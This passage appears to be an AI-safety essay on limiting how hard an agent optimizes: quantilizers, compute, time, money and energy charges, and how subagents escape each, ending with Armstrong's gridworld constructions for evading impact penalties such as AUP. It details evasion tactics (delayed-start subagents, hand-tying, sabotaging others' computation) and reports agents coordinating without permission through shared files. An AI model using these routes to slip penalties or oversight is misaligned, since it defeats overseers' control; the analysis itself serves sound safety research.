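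Ethereum's developers welcome this because gas exists to protect the computers that have to rerun every transaction, and a short proof saves them work. But a self-compute penalty is supposed to limit how hard the agent searches, and a short proof doesn't make a search done elsewhere any milder.

### Helpers that stop at good enough

A subagent with a tiny budget can still propose a plan that is both extreme and obvious, so counting computation does not rule out such plans. A designer might therefore require the helpers themselves to be mild.

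Arbital uses θ (theta) for the degree of mildness and describes a hoped-for method of optimizing that keeps θ stable. A θ-mild agent could then build other θ-mild agents, but not ones that optimize harder.

The proposal also covers optimizers that nobody set out to build, which Arbital calls daemons. For instance, an agent might hold a large tournament between candidate programs to find one that schedules deliveries well, and the winner might itself plan and search. The proposal would count that program's optimizing power towards the total, so the agent would have to reject the tournament if the total were too high.

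Only some ways of deciding pass this requirement on by themselves. Arbital distinguishes reflective stability from a weaker property, reflective consistency, which an agent has if it approves of its own way of deciding. A satisficer is reflectively consistent because building another satisficer may well meet its threshold, but it is not reflectively stable because building a maximizer may meet the threshold too.

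According to Arbital, forcing a satisficer to stay mild would require running all its reasoning locally, on fixed algorithms that definitely do not maximize, and letting it build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. Under these restrictions, it could not create subagents.

The quantilizer, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, looks more promising. Taylor and colleagues describe an agent that ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and then picks at random from, say, the top 1%. The 1% is measured by a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimizing. With 1,000 equally likely actions, the agent picks one of the best ten, each with probability 0.1. Each of those ten is now 100 times likelier than before, and with a 1% cutoff no action can ever exceed that increase.

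This limit also applies to building a maximizer. If the base distribution gives that action a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer will take it with a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if it ranks the action first. A satisficer has no such limit and will build a maximizer whenever that is the first acceptable plan it finds.

According to Arbital, a deeper reason to quantilize is that it is the best strategy for an agent that fears an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, as long as ordinary behaviour still turns out tolerably on average. A maximizer steers the world towards one outcome that would otherwise be very unlikely, so the adversary could make that outcome terrible with hardly any effect on the average for ordinary behaviour. A quantilizer therefore avoids narrowing the future so far, even when this means giving up very valuable outcomes.

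The quantilizer depends on its base distribution, which Taylor and colleagues consider the main difficulty. The distribution has to be safe to sample from, and its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Subagents have made this harder. If a designer built the base distribution from records of current coding agents, and one in five plans in those records started a subagent, a limit of 100 times would only restrain the quantilizer from starting unusual subagents.

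A further problem, which neither Arbital nor Taylor and colleagues discuss, is that a group of mild helpers need not be mild. Suppose the main agent starts 100 quantilizers, asks each for a plan and carries out the plan most likely to succeed. Each helper proposes the one-in-a-million action at most once in 10,000 times, but the chance that at least one of them proposes it can be almost one in 100. The main agent will choose it whenever it ranks highest. To keep the group within the original limit of 100 times, each helper would have to pick at random from ordinary plans, leaving all the optimizing to the main agent.

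### Limits that can be copied

The processor limit and the quantilizers both fail because the designer gives each helper its own copy of a limit that the whole group should share. Other limits still work when copied. For example, if none of ten helpers has internet access, the group has none either.

Current agent systems rely heavily on limits of this kind. Anthropic suggests restricting the tools that a subagent can use. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex subagent inherits its parent's sandbox mode, which controls access to files and the network, unless the subagent's definition specifies a different mode.

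An agent can also pass shutdown behaviour on to its helpers. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. Nayebi (2026) restates five conditions for this from an earlier paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. The first is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the earlier paper, adds that the agent should have no incentive to press the button itself or to stop others from pressing it. The agent also has to pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new subsystems it creates.

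If every helper has a working button, pressing them all stops the whole group, however many helpers there are. Testing one helper is also fairly simple, since a tester can press its button and see whether it stops. Mildness is harder to test, because a tester can observe it only when a helper could have chosen a more extreme plan and did not.

Even so, Soares and colleagues did not solve the problem, since none of the utility functions they examined provably met all their conditions. An objective that rewards an agent for shutting itself down gives it no reason to build helpers that shut down too, just as a penalty on its own computation gives it no reason to build helpers that compute little. Mildness is likely to be even harder to pass on than shutdown.

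### Removing the reason to delegate

Under all these limits, an agent would still gain from a helper that escapes them. Taylor and colleagues hoped to eliminate this incentive rather than just outweigh it. An AI system that is unsure of its goal, for example, may defer to people, and its caution can outweigh the usual reasons to acquire resources. But if it becomes confident in a wrong goal, those reasons take over at once. Counting the computation of descendants also only outweighs the incentive to delegate, and only while the meter works.

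Taylor and colleagues take their model for removing an incentive from research on shutdown. Several designs try to let people switch an agent from one objective to another without giving the agent any reason to cause or prevent the switch. They judge that all these designs leave much to be desired, but suggest that a satisfactory one might also work for other incentives, such as an agent's incentive to change how much computation it can use. An agent without that incentive would be indifferent to whether a rented server was available.

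A self-compute penalty makes this more difficult because it gives the agent another reason to delegate. The designer could try to cancel that reason by charging the agent for delegating. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.00001, an agent that delegated a job of 1,000 units and spent 100 on instructing and checking saved 0.009 in penalty, so the charge would be 0.009. To set it, the designer has to know that the job would have taken the agent 1,000 units, although the agent never did it. If the estimate is too low, the agent still delegates, and if it is too high, the agent avoids useful helpers. The charge also doesn't offset any gain from a better result.

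### Who vouches for a helper

If helpers must be mild, someone has to decide which helpers qualify. The agent is a poor judge because, under a self-compute penalty, it gains from a helper that searches hard, and any effort it puts into examining the helper lowers its own score.

The designer could approve helpers in advance. Approving a budget is fairly simple, because software can read the number and enforce it. Approving how a helper makes decisions is harder, because there is no agreed measure of how hard a neural network optimizes, and nobody can yet tell by inspecting the network. The designer would have to test the helper on tasks where an extreme plan is available. If the helper never chooses the extreme plan in 300 tests, the designer can be about 95% confident that it does so less than 1% of the time. An agent that uses the helper 1,000 times could still get as many as ten extreme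 plans.

Such tests are informative only about the model the designer tested. Merbaum and colleagues' method for checking that an answer came from a particular model could help an agent show that it had used an approved helper and not a substitute. The proof would not cover the agent's instructions, though, and a mild model will supply ever better plans if the agent asks for them a thousand times.

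Rules about what an agent builds do not cover helpers that already exist. The agent did not create the route-planning service, market or freelance engineer it uses, and it cannot pass its limit on to them because they have no reason to accept it. Its designers could forbid it to use any helper without an approved limit, but it would then lose most outside services, including harmless ones.

Agents that run side by side raise the same problem without any outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI and investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents had coordinated without permission during training and security tests. As Sunehag describes it, the agents used shared files as message boards, leaving findings and tasks for later runs. Agents with other assignments followed the notes, joined the shared projects and abandoned their own work. Nobody has reported that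 these agents were trying to save computation. But none of them had started the others, so a ledger of descendants would have recorded hundreds of separate runs, each using only its own share.

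## Charging for computation anywhere in the world

A ledger of descendants misses every helper that the agent did not start. A designer could instead penalize the agent for all the extra computation it causes, whoever performs it. The difficulty, as Kinniment noted, is that the penalty should cover the agent's delegates and successors but not all future human thinking. The most natural way of counting comes close to penalizing the agent for future human thinking while exempting its delegates and successors.

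### The world with and without the agent

Write W(π) for the total computation that the world performs if the agent follows plan π, and W(0) for the total under a baseline, such as a world in which the agent does nothing. The agent then maximizes

V − λ(W(π) − W(0))

This seems to remove the need for a system boundary, because computation counts whether a program, a rented machine or a brain does it. It handles subagents well. A subagent runs only because the agent started it, so the difference includes all its computation and that of any subagents it starts.

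To try the charge on people, we need to estimate how much computation human thinking uses. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) roughly estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts. A brain's calculation may not be the same as a chip's, but the figure gives an idea of the sizes. For comparison, we use two invented machines, a server that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a rival company's data centre that performs 10²⁰.

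| Event | Computation done for the agent | Change in the world's total |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst works on the agent's question for eight hours | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | About 0 |
| A server that would have stood idle runs for the agent for a day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| A server that another customer would have used runs for the agent for a day | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | About 0 |
| A patient whom the agent cures thinks for forty more years | 0 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
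| The agent slows the rival's data centre by a tenth for a day | 0 | −8.6 × 10²³ |

The charge does not apply to the analyst's work, because her brain would have been busy anyway, with another client's question or a crossword. It does not apply to the server either if the agent outbid another customer for it. In both cases the agent gets its thinking done without increasing the total amount of computation in the world. If the provider later buys more machines to meet the demand, though, part of the charge applies after all.

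The cure adds more to the world's total than anything else in the table, although none of that thinking is for the agent. Suppose λ is 10⁻²³ per operation, so that a job of 10²⁰ operations carries a penalty of 0.001, and the best possible result is worth 1. The penalty for the cure is then 126, so the agent will refuse to provide it even if finding it took no effort. Other good outcomes are penalized in the same way. An agent that designed a cheaper chip would be penalized for everything that people went on to compute with it.

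Slowing the rival's data centre for a day earns the agent 8.6, more than eight times what it could earn by doing its task perfectly. The agent also earns credit for every hour of human thought it prevents, at the same rate as it is penalised for the patient's thinking, so closing a research institute or shortening someone's life would raise its score. The penalty was meant to make the agent do less, but it would also give the agent a strong reason to interfere with everyone else.

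### Repairs

A designer might give no credit for computation below the baseline, so that the charge never falls below zero. The agent then gains nothing from suppressing computation when it has no charge to cancel, but it can still do so to cancel a charge. For example, slowing the rival's data centre by a tenth for fifteen days would cancel the whole charge for the cure.

A better penalty would add up how far each computer and each brain departs from its own baseline, whether up or down. The agent would then incur as large a penalty for slowing the rival as for speeding it up. But it would still incur no penalty for the analyst and a penalty of 126 for the cure.

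Leaving human brains out of the count means that the patient's own thoughts no longer add to the charge. The charge loses little coverage, because hiring a person barely changes the difference anyway. The patient's computers still count. If she uses a phone that performs 10¹² operations a second for three hours a day, she adds about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations in forty years, which raises the agent's charge by 0.0016. That is small enough for one patient, but a million patients would raise it by about 1,600, so the agent would still refuse to do good on a large scale.

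All these versions count computation that the agent causes. A charge could instead count computation that the agent uses, applying Horsman and colleagues' test of whether the agent encodes a question and decodes an answer. This would correctly count all of the analyst's and the server's computation, whatever they would otherwise have been doing, and none of the patient's or the rival's. However, somebody would have to trace where the agent's answers come from.

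The use test fails for successors, because an agent that builds a successor and shuts down never reads the successor's answers. The designer would also have to charge for computation that others perform in pursuit of the agent's goal, which could again include human thinking. Suppose an agent tasked with curing Parkinson's disease persuades a government to pay for research. Hundreds of scientists then pursue the agent's goal because of what the agent did, though they may have wanted a cure all along. Whether the agent has delegated its thinking or only persuaded others depends on why the scientists are working and how far it directs them, and a count of operations measures neither. This seems to me the hardest part of Kinniment's difficulty, and better measurement would not remove it.

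### Payoffs that depend on other people's programs

Game theory already has a place for charges of this kind. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, describe games in which each player chooses a program instead of a move. Each program has a complexity on each input, which might be its running time or the memory it uses. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ(t, a, c)

where t lists what the players privately know, a lists their actions and c lists the complexities of all the players' programs. So a player's payoff can depend on how hard other machines work. Halpern and Pass mention a player who is happy as long as his program takes fewer steps than somebody else's.

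One of their examples, with a small addition, shows the difference this makes. A player receives a random odd number of 31 digits and must say whether it is prime. A right answer pays 2, a wrong answer loses 1,000, and declining to answer pays 1. Running a program for two units of time or longer costs her 2, and testing the number takes longer than that. Testing would leave her with 0, so she does best to decline.

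The original example can be extended with a second player, who receives the same number and, if the first player asks, tests it and sends her the answer. She can ask, read his answer and repeat it in less than two units of time. If her payoff depends only on her own program, she scores 2 by asking him. If it also falls by 2 when his program runs for two units or longer, asking him leaves her with 0, so she does better to decline and score 1.

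It does so because the second player was in the game from the start. Halpern and Pass fix the set of players before the game begins, so a program that an agent writes during the game has no entry in c. In their games with communication, messages pass through a mediator, which is also a program with no entry in c. In games with several rounds, they treat nature as a mediator too. If an agent learned something from a wind tunnel, the tunnel would count as part of nature, and the formula would include no complexity for its work unless the designer had made it a player.

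They also do not charge players for working out which program is best to use, because they assume that players already know this from experience or analysis. But a self-compute penalty is meant to limit that search. Halpern and Pass allow the complexity function to include a charge for finding a new strategy, though somebody has to decide how large it is.

An earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), considers coalitions in which one machine controls several players. The coalition's complexity need not be the sum or the maximum of its members' complexities, even if each member computes independently. It is also unclear how to define a single member's complexity when computation has a cost. An agent that directs subagents is in much the same position, so the theory doesn't supply a rule for dividing up their work.

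It also doesn't rule out the perverse incentives. If a player's payoff falls when another program computes more, it rises when that program computes less, so a player who could sabotage the program would have a reason to. Halpern and Pass show how to reason about players once we know their payoffs, but the designer still has to decide which programs belong in c and how to measure them when they run in somebody's head.

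### Elapsed time

A designer can avoid counting computation altogether by charging for time. Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2019 that an AI should maximize

U(T) − λT

The AI chooses T, the time from the start until it finishes. U scores the state of the world at time T and ranges from U_min to U_max. The AI never does better by continuing past (U_max − U_min)/λ, because by then the penalty exceeds anything it could gain. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.001 per hour, the limit is 1,000 hours.

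Linsefors preferred charging for physical time rather than processor cycles because she expected fewer loopholes, and she thought a charge on physical time would be robust under delegation. It is robust when the agent uses a single helper, because an hour passes whether the agent does the thinking itself, waits for a subagent or asks a person, and the designer does not need to know which. Of the charges considered here, only this one needs neither a boundary nor an estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

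An agent can escape a charge on elapsed time by using parallel helpers, just as it can escape a charge on the longest path through a job. Suppose each ticket in the ticket machine takes a minute to draw, and each minute lowers the player's score by 0.005. A player working alone draws ten tickets on average and scores 0.90. If she can start 100 helpers at once, each draws one ticket in the first minute, the best ticket averages 0.99, and she scores 0.985. With 10,000 helpers she scores 0.995. Every additional helper raises her score a little, so she always has a reason to add more.

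A time charge does restrain work in which each step has to wait for the one before. It would also discourage the traffic-light agent from running 32 trials on the streets, one per day. But if the agent could try a different plan in each of 32 towns at once, it would finish in a day.

Readers of the proposal also worried that speed can be dangerous. Suppose the AI has to build a widget, and the parts take weeks to arrive through normal channels. One reader pointed out that the AI could get the widget sooner by threatening the world with nuclear weapons, so that everyone at the widget factory worked without rest until they died. Others doubted that the AI would be mild at all, since it still searches for the best combination of plan and finishing time. I think they are right, because U(T) − λT does not discourage an enormous search in the first minute.

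The objective also doesn't cover what happens after T. Linsefors considered rewarding the AI for being switched off by then, but she found no good objective definition of "switched off". Her best attempt relied on a person looking at the state of the world and agreeing that the AI and all its subagents and successors were off. This definition again depends on identifying subagents, which is left to a human judge.

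### Money

Tokens, experiments and human labour can all be measured in money. In July 2026, METR published a method that uses this common measure to compare AI agents with human researchers. It draws a curve for each, showing how much improvement they achieve for a given number of dollars. Agents tend to do better than humans on small budgets and worse on large ones. The budget at which the two curves cross is the agent's "expenditure horizon".

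METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard fastest on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, the volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each step. The interviews and the model's estimates both pointed to very roughly 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

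Six AI models then tried to speed up an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each. METR's recheck of the results found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made the training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had only pursued apparent gains that were random noise, so their horizons were zero. The figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If each 1% speedup costs $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

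METR designed this as a measurement, not a penalty, but its accounts show why a designer might want to charge an agent for the money it spends. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so if an agent spent $10,000, a charge on its own tokens would have covered only about $1,000 to $3,000. The rest paid for processors to try out ideas, and much of the search happened in those experiments. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of its solution.

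The measurement becomes a penalty if spending counts against the score. A companion note by METR (2026) describes such a score, U(s, x), where s is the result and x is the money spent. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each dollar, which is the self-compute penalty with dollars in place of computation. The note adds that x should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment.

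A charge on spending misses anything the agent gets for free. METR estimates that the speedrun's contributors put in about 1,650 hours, which it values at $250,000. They were volunteers, so an agent that had organized the contest and paid only its own expenses would have had their skilled thinking almost free. Computing can also be free. One of the two contributors experimented on a processor that Google lends out at no charge, and a sponsor gave the other more than $3,000 worth of computing. METR left computing out of its human costs because the sums were modest. An agent that takes over other people's machines without permission also pays nothing for computing.

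The designer could charge the agent the market price for free help, as METR did when it put a wage on the volunteers' time. Someone would then have to find out how long the helpers worked. METR's language model, given the finished code and the discussion around it, estimated a total for six steps about 37% below the contributors' own figure. For one step, it estimated about 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, having read and experimented extensively. Estimating the hours would be even harder if the agent gained from a low estimate.

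Price is also a poor measure of the amount of thinking. According to Redwood Research, on the longest tasks that current frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate, the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would. If a person charges $150 an hour, $100 buys 40 minutes of their work, or AI work that would take them about 22 hours. Charging the agent money therefore steers it away from people and towards other AI systems, which are easier to run in large numbers.

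As computing gets cheaper, a fixed charge per dollar also permits more of it. Suppose a ticket costs 0.045 in the ticket machine, so that the player stops at 0.70. If the price of computing falls to a tenth and the charge per dollar stays the same, she stops at about 0.91. She now optimizes harder, although her objective hasn't changed. The designer would have to keep raising the charge as computing prices fell, and the higher charge would also apply to the paint for the pink car. If the charge covered only net spending, the agent could also offset it by earning money, which would give it a new reason to acquire resources.

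### Energy and negentropy

In the comments on Kinniment's post, a reader suggested charging the agent for negentropy instead of computing time or energy, because the system would then be "genuinely bounded". Negentropy measures how far something is from the state in which it can do no more work. A full battery has more of it than an empty one, and every real machine uses some up by turning useful energy into waste heat.

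The suggestion rests on a physical limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is now the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule pays for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit is the same whoever owns the machine and whatever it is made of. A subagent, a stranger's server and an odd physical device would all have to draw on the same stock.

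Negentropy has an advantage over energy here because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so it is a hundred times lower at 3 kelvin than at 300. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that beings who thought ever more slowly as the universe cooled could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite store of energy. Erasing a bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy to its surroundings at any temperature, so moving to a cold place would not reduce a negentropy charge.

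But today's computers use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 150 femtojoules (150 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) for one operation on 16-bit numbers. *Scenarios and branch points* estimates that such an operation loses between 16 and 64 bits, so the chip uses between about 800,000 and 3 million times the minimum. If a designer set the charge to suit today's chips, the agent could do vastly more thinking for the same charge on better ones. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls the bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers, since they work under constraints that increase the energy they need.

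The limit also applies only to erasure, most of which a computer can avoid. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation reversibly if it keeps a record of its steps, as *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In principle, such a machine could reach its answer by drifting at random, without energy to push it forward, but a computation of t steps would take about t² steps of drifting.

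Even erasing a bit need not waste any work. Condon and colleagues describe a particle in a cylinder, where the top half stands for 1 and the bottom half for 0. A piston erases the bit by squeezing the particle into the bottom half. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting it back out just as slowly recovers all the work. A patient agent could therefore, in principle, think for a very long time while using almost no negentropy, so the charge would not bound the system. In practice, a charge would still limit the agent, because reversible machines are not ready for widespread use and clearing Bennett's record also takes resources.

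How much negentropy a computation uses also depends on how the machine arranges it. For example, Condon and colleagues consider a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1, using n − 1 gates that each combine two values. If the gates form a tree, in which many pairs combine at the same time, the irrecoverable loss grows in proportion to n. If they form a chain that takes in one bit after another, the loss stays below a fixed amount however large n is. The chain is slower, so an agent would prefer it if penalized for using negentropy but would prefer the tree if penalized for taking time.

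In ordinary chips, most of the energy goes on moving data. Fetching a bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of the arithmetic done on it. A program that often rereads main memory would be charged much more than one that does the same arithmetic on numbers already on the chip.

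A more basic objection is that much besides thinking uses energy. At 150 femtojoules each, 10²⁰ operations take 15 megajoules, roughly the energy in half a litre of petrol. If an agent planning a van's deliveries could save a litre of petrol by doing another 10²⁰ operations, an energy charge would reward it for doing them, even though the charge was meant to make it stop planning.

Someone also has to decide whose energy counts. If the agent is penalized only for power on its own meter, it can avoid the penalty by using somebody else's. If it is penalized for all the extra energy the world uses, curing a patient is again penalized, because her brain will use about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over forty years, not counting the energy she uses to heat her home or travel. Delegating to the analyst still avoids the penalty, because her brain uses about 80 watt-hours in a working day whoever she works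 for.

### Charges and helpers

These charges miss different helpers, so a designer could combine them. An agent charged for both time and money would be penalized for renting a thousand servers or for waiting a month for a single volunteer. It could still use a thousand volunteers or hijacked machines at once with little penalty. Adding an energy charge would catch the hijacked machines if they would otherwise have been idle, but it would also penalize the agent for the van's petrol and the patient's heating.

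| Charge | Subagent | Paid service | Free service | Person | Physical process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own computation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Computation by the agent and its descendants | Counted | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| World computation above a baseline | Counted | Counted if the machine would have been idle | Counted if the machine would have been idle | Mostly missed | Depends on what counts as computing |
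| Elapsed time | Only the slowest of those working at once | Only the slowest | Only the slowest | Only the slowest | Only the slowest |
| Money | Counted if the agent pays to run it | Counted | Missed | Wages counted, volunteers missed | Only the equipment counted |
| World energy use above a baseline | Counted | Extra power counted | Extra power counted | Mostly missed | Counted, whether or not it replaces thinking |

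## The subagent problem for impact measures, compared

Subagents also defeat penalties unrelated to computation. An impact measure penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, or its own power over the world, relative to a baseline. In 2020, researchers worked out in detail how an agent could escape such a penalty by building a subagent. Their results help distinguish the parts of the self-compute loophole that are specific to computation from those that affect any penalty aimed at a single agent.

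### Attainable utility

Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact measure at the centre of this work, which Turner explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and a set of auxiliary goals, which they can generate at random. The agent's attainable utility for an auxiliary goal is how well it could achieve that goal if it switched to pursuing it. AUP penalizes any action that changes the agent's attainable utility for these goals. The hope is that an agent that stays able to do many different things will also stay able to do what its designers really wanted but never managed to write down.

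The penalty for taking action a in situation s is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Here ∅ means doing nothing for one turn, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent can expect on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward for its real task falls by the penalty times a weight ω. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

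In one of their test environments, the agent can reach its goal by pushing a box permanently into a corner or by taking a slightly longer path around it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one auxiliary goal is to have the box in the middle of the room and another is to reach the far wall. An idle agent could expect 0.8 on the first and 0.9 on the second. After pushing the box into the corner, the agent could expect 0 and 0.9. The penalty for pushing the box is 0.8, or 0.47 after dividing by the idle agent's total of 1.7. The longer path changes these values little. Turner said that in later experiments with larger environments a single random auxiliary goal was enough, and that the penalized agent sometimes did better at its original task than an agent without the penalty.

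The baseline in this formula is the world in which the agent skips one turn. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the problems with other baselines that designers have tried. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on, the agent has a reason to undo changes that other people make. The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted, removes that reason but rewards the agent for cancelling its own good work. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Turner, gave the example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

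The stepwise inaction baseline, which AUP uses, avoids this by resetting each turn, but it can penalize an agent for preventing damage it set in motion. If an agent opens a door on a windy day and a vase inside is about to blow over, the broken vase becomes the new default, so closing the door would count as an impact. To catch delayed effects, designers also add rollouts, which compare the state some turns after the agent acts with the state if it had done nothing.

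### A subagent that waits two turns

Armstrong, who had raised the subagent problem in 2015, returned to it in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His example is a gridworld, a floor of squares on which a robot, A, moves one square per turn. A earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot moves onto a blue button, and the reward shrinks by a factor γ (gamma) for every turn this takes. The only auxiliary goal works the same way, but for a red button. The designers care about the red button only because the ability to reach it stands in for power. A is next to three parts that it can assemble into a second robot, the subagent.

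A starts eight moves from the red button, so its attainable utility there is γ⁸. Armstrong doesn't give γ a value, but if it were 0.95, the attainable utility would be about 0.66.

Under the stepwise baseline, A can proceed as follows:

1. It assembles the subagent without legs. A turn spent building leaves A as far from the red button as a turn spent idle, so there is no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to do whatever A wants done. This doesn't change how fast A could reach the red button either.
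3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. A subagent that moved at once might press the red button before A could, or get in A's way, and either would change A's attainable utility. The two idle turns prevent both.
4. From then on, A does nothing. The penalty compares what A does with doing nothing, so it is zero for ever, whatever the subagent does.

The subagent is now free of any penalty. In *Appendix*, an earlier post about how a subagent could become powerful, Armstrong gives a more vivid example of the danger, in which some squares permanently give a robot the ability to teleport. When A acts alone, the penalty works, and A zigzags down a long corridor so that it never gets closer to those squares than it was at the start. But if building a subagent takes at least three fewer turns than the walk, A builds one, and the subagent goes straight to the nearest of those squares.

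Armstrong also argued that the trick does not depend on the layout. The agent can program the subagent to watch what the agent does on the next turn. If the agent starts to pursue any auxiliary goal, the subagent takes itself apart. Otherwise the subagent does as it likes. The agent's prospects on every auxiliary goal are then the same as if it had built nothing, so the penalty for building is zero. In practice, the agent has to finalize the program before building the body, because a half-finished robot that it could still reprogram might add to its abilities. Armstrong thought this step was the part of his argument most open to criticism, but he expected a very capable agent to manage it, since nobody had shown that it was impossible.

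Rollouts alone do not close the loophole. If the rollout assumes that A will follow some fixed policy, the subagent can preserve A's prospects while A follows that policy and act freely once A departs from it. This workaround fails only if A actually follows the assumed policy. If A is assumed to do nothing and does nothing, the subagent cannot distinguish the rollout from reality, and the measure works much like the inaction baseline.

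### The short corridor

Under the inaction baseline, A cannot remove the penalty by standing still, because the comparison is always with a world in which it never acted. In the gridworld, A would still be at its starting position in that world, where its attainable utility for the red button is 0.66.

Suppose the penalty applies only when A's attainable utility rises above 0.66, so that A must stay at least eight moves from the red button to avoid it. The short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. On the square beside the red button, A's attainable utility would be 0.95, a gain of 0.29. With ω at 10, the penalty for that square alone would be larger than any reward from the blue button. A therefore takes a winding corridor that stays far enough from the red button, but the trip takes 28 turns and reduces the reward to 0.24.

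A subagent can walk down the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns without penalty, because the formula measures how quickly A could press the red button, and A is still at the start. If building the subagent takes five turns, the reward is 0.49, about twice what A gets by walking. Building it is worthwhile whenever that takes fewer than 19 turns.

This works only if A gives up control of the subagent. If A could order the subagent to go south as it passed the red button, and the subagent obeyed, A would be one turn from pressing the button and would incur the penalty.

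The subagent is also constrained. Suppose the red button lies in the corridor, where anyone passing has to step on it. As the subagent approaches, A's expected reward for the red button rises towards 1, because A only has to wait. This penalises A, so A does better to send the subagent the long way round. A must therefore avoid gaining the power to press the red button, while the subagent only has to avoid pressing it. Armstrong shows how weak the subagent's constraint is with a variant in which the red button gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can step on it, wait one extra turn and walk on, but A cannot do this without a penalty, because its attainable utility is calculated as if it would stop at the right moment to get the reward.

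A penalty for losing power is harder to escape. Suppose A has to give the subagent its own legs. If the subagent is independent, A can no longer reach the red button, and A's attainable utility falls to zero. A can avoid this loss only if the subagent obeys it. AUP penalizes losses as well as gains, so the subagent would have to stay close enough to press the red button on A's orders, but take exactly eight turns to do so. Armstrong thinks an intelligent subagent could meet such conditions.

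He compared AUP with two other measures. Twenty billion questions, from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, compares an enormous list of facts with what they would have been without the agent's actions. Naiff and Goel mention the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as possible entries. Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes the agent for losing the ability to reach possible states of the world. Its formula averages, over all states x, the quantity

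max( R(baseline; x) − R(now; x), 0 )

where R is close to 1 for a state the agent could reach quickly and 0 for one it could never reach. Breaking a vase costs the agent every state in which the vase is whole. Gaining power costs it nothing.

| Measure | Could the agent build the subagent without a penalty? | Does it defeat the stepwise baseline? | Does it defeat the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
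| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability and attainable utility are indexical penalties because they are defined by what one particular agent could do. Twenty billion questions is not indexical, and under the inaction baseline it treats a change made by a subagent like any other. The stepwise baseline is defined by what would have happened if that particular agent had been idle for a turn, so using it makes all the measures vulnerable to the subagent problem.

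Armstrong judged that the subagent undermines the spirit of AUP far more than that of relative reachability, because AUP was meant to keep the agent weak and relative reachability was meant to keep the world's options open. Naiff and Goel argue that the subagent is a problem for relative reachability too, because it lets the agent gain power, and a sufficiently powerful agent can make drastic changes while still being able to reach all the states that the measure protects.

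### Tying one's own hands

Armstrong's general diagnosis is that an impact penalty defined by the agent's possible future actions gives the agent a reason to restrict those actions. In the gridworld, A could do this without a subagent by disabling its own ability to turn while walking. Because a robot that cannot turn cannot reach the red button, A could then go straight down the short corridor, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

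A subagent is a very flexible way to escape an impact penalty. In the extreme case, Armstrong imagines the original agent, A, sealed inside the subagent. The subagent has promised to obey A in circumstances that will never arise, which keeps A's measured abilities at whatever level avoids the penalty. The subagent is in effect the original agent with fewer restrictions.

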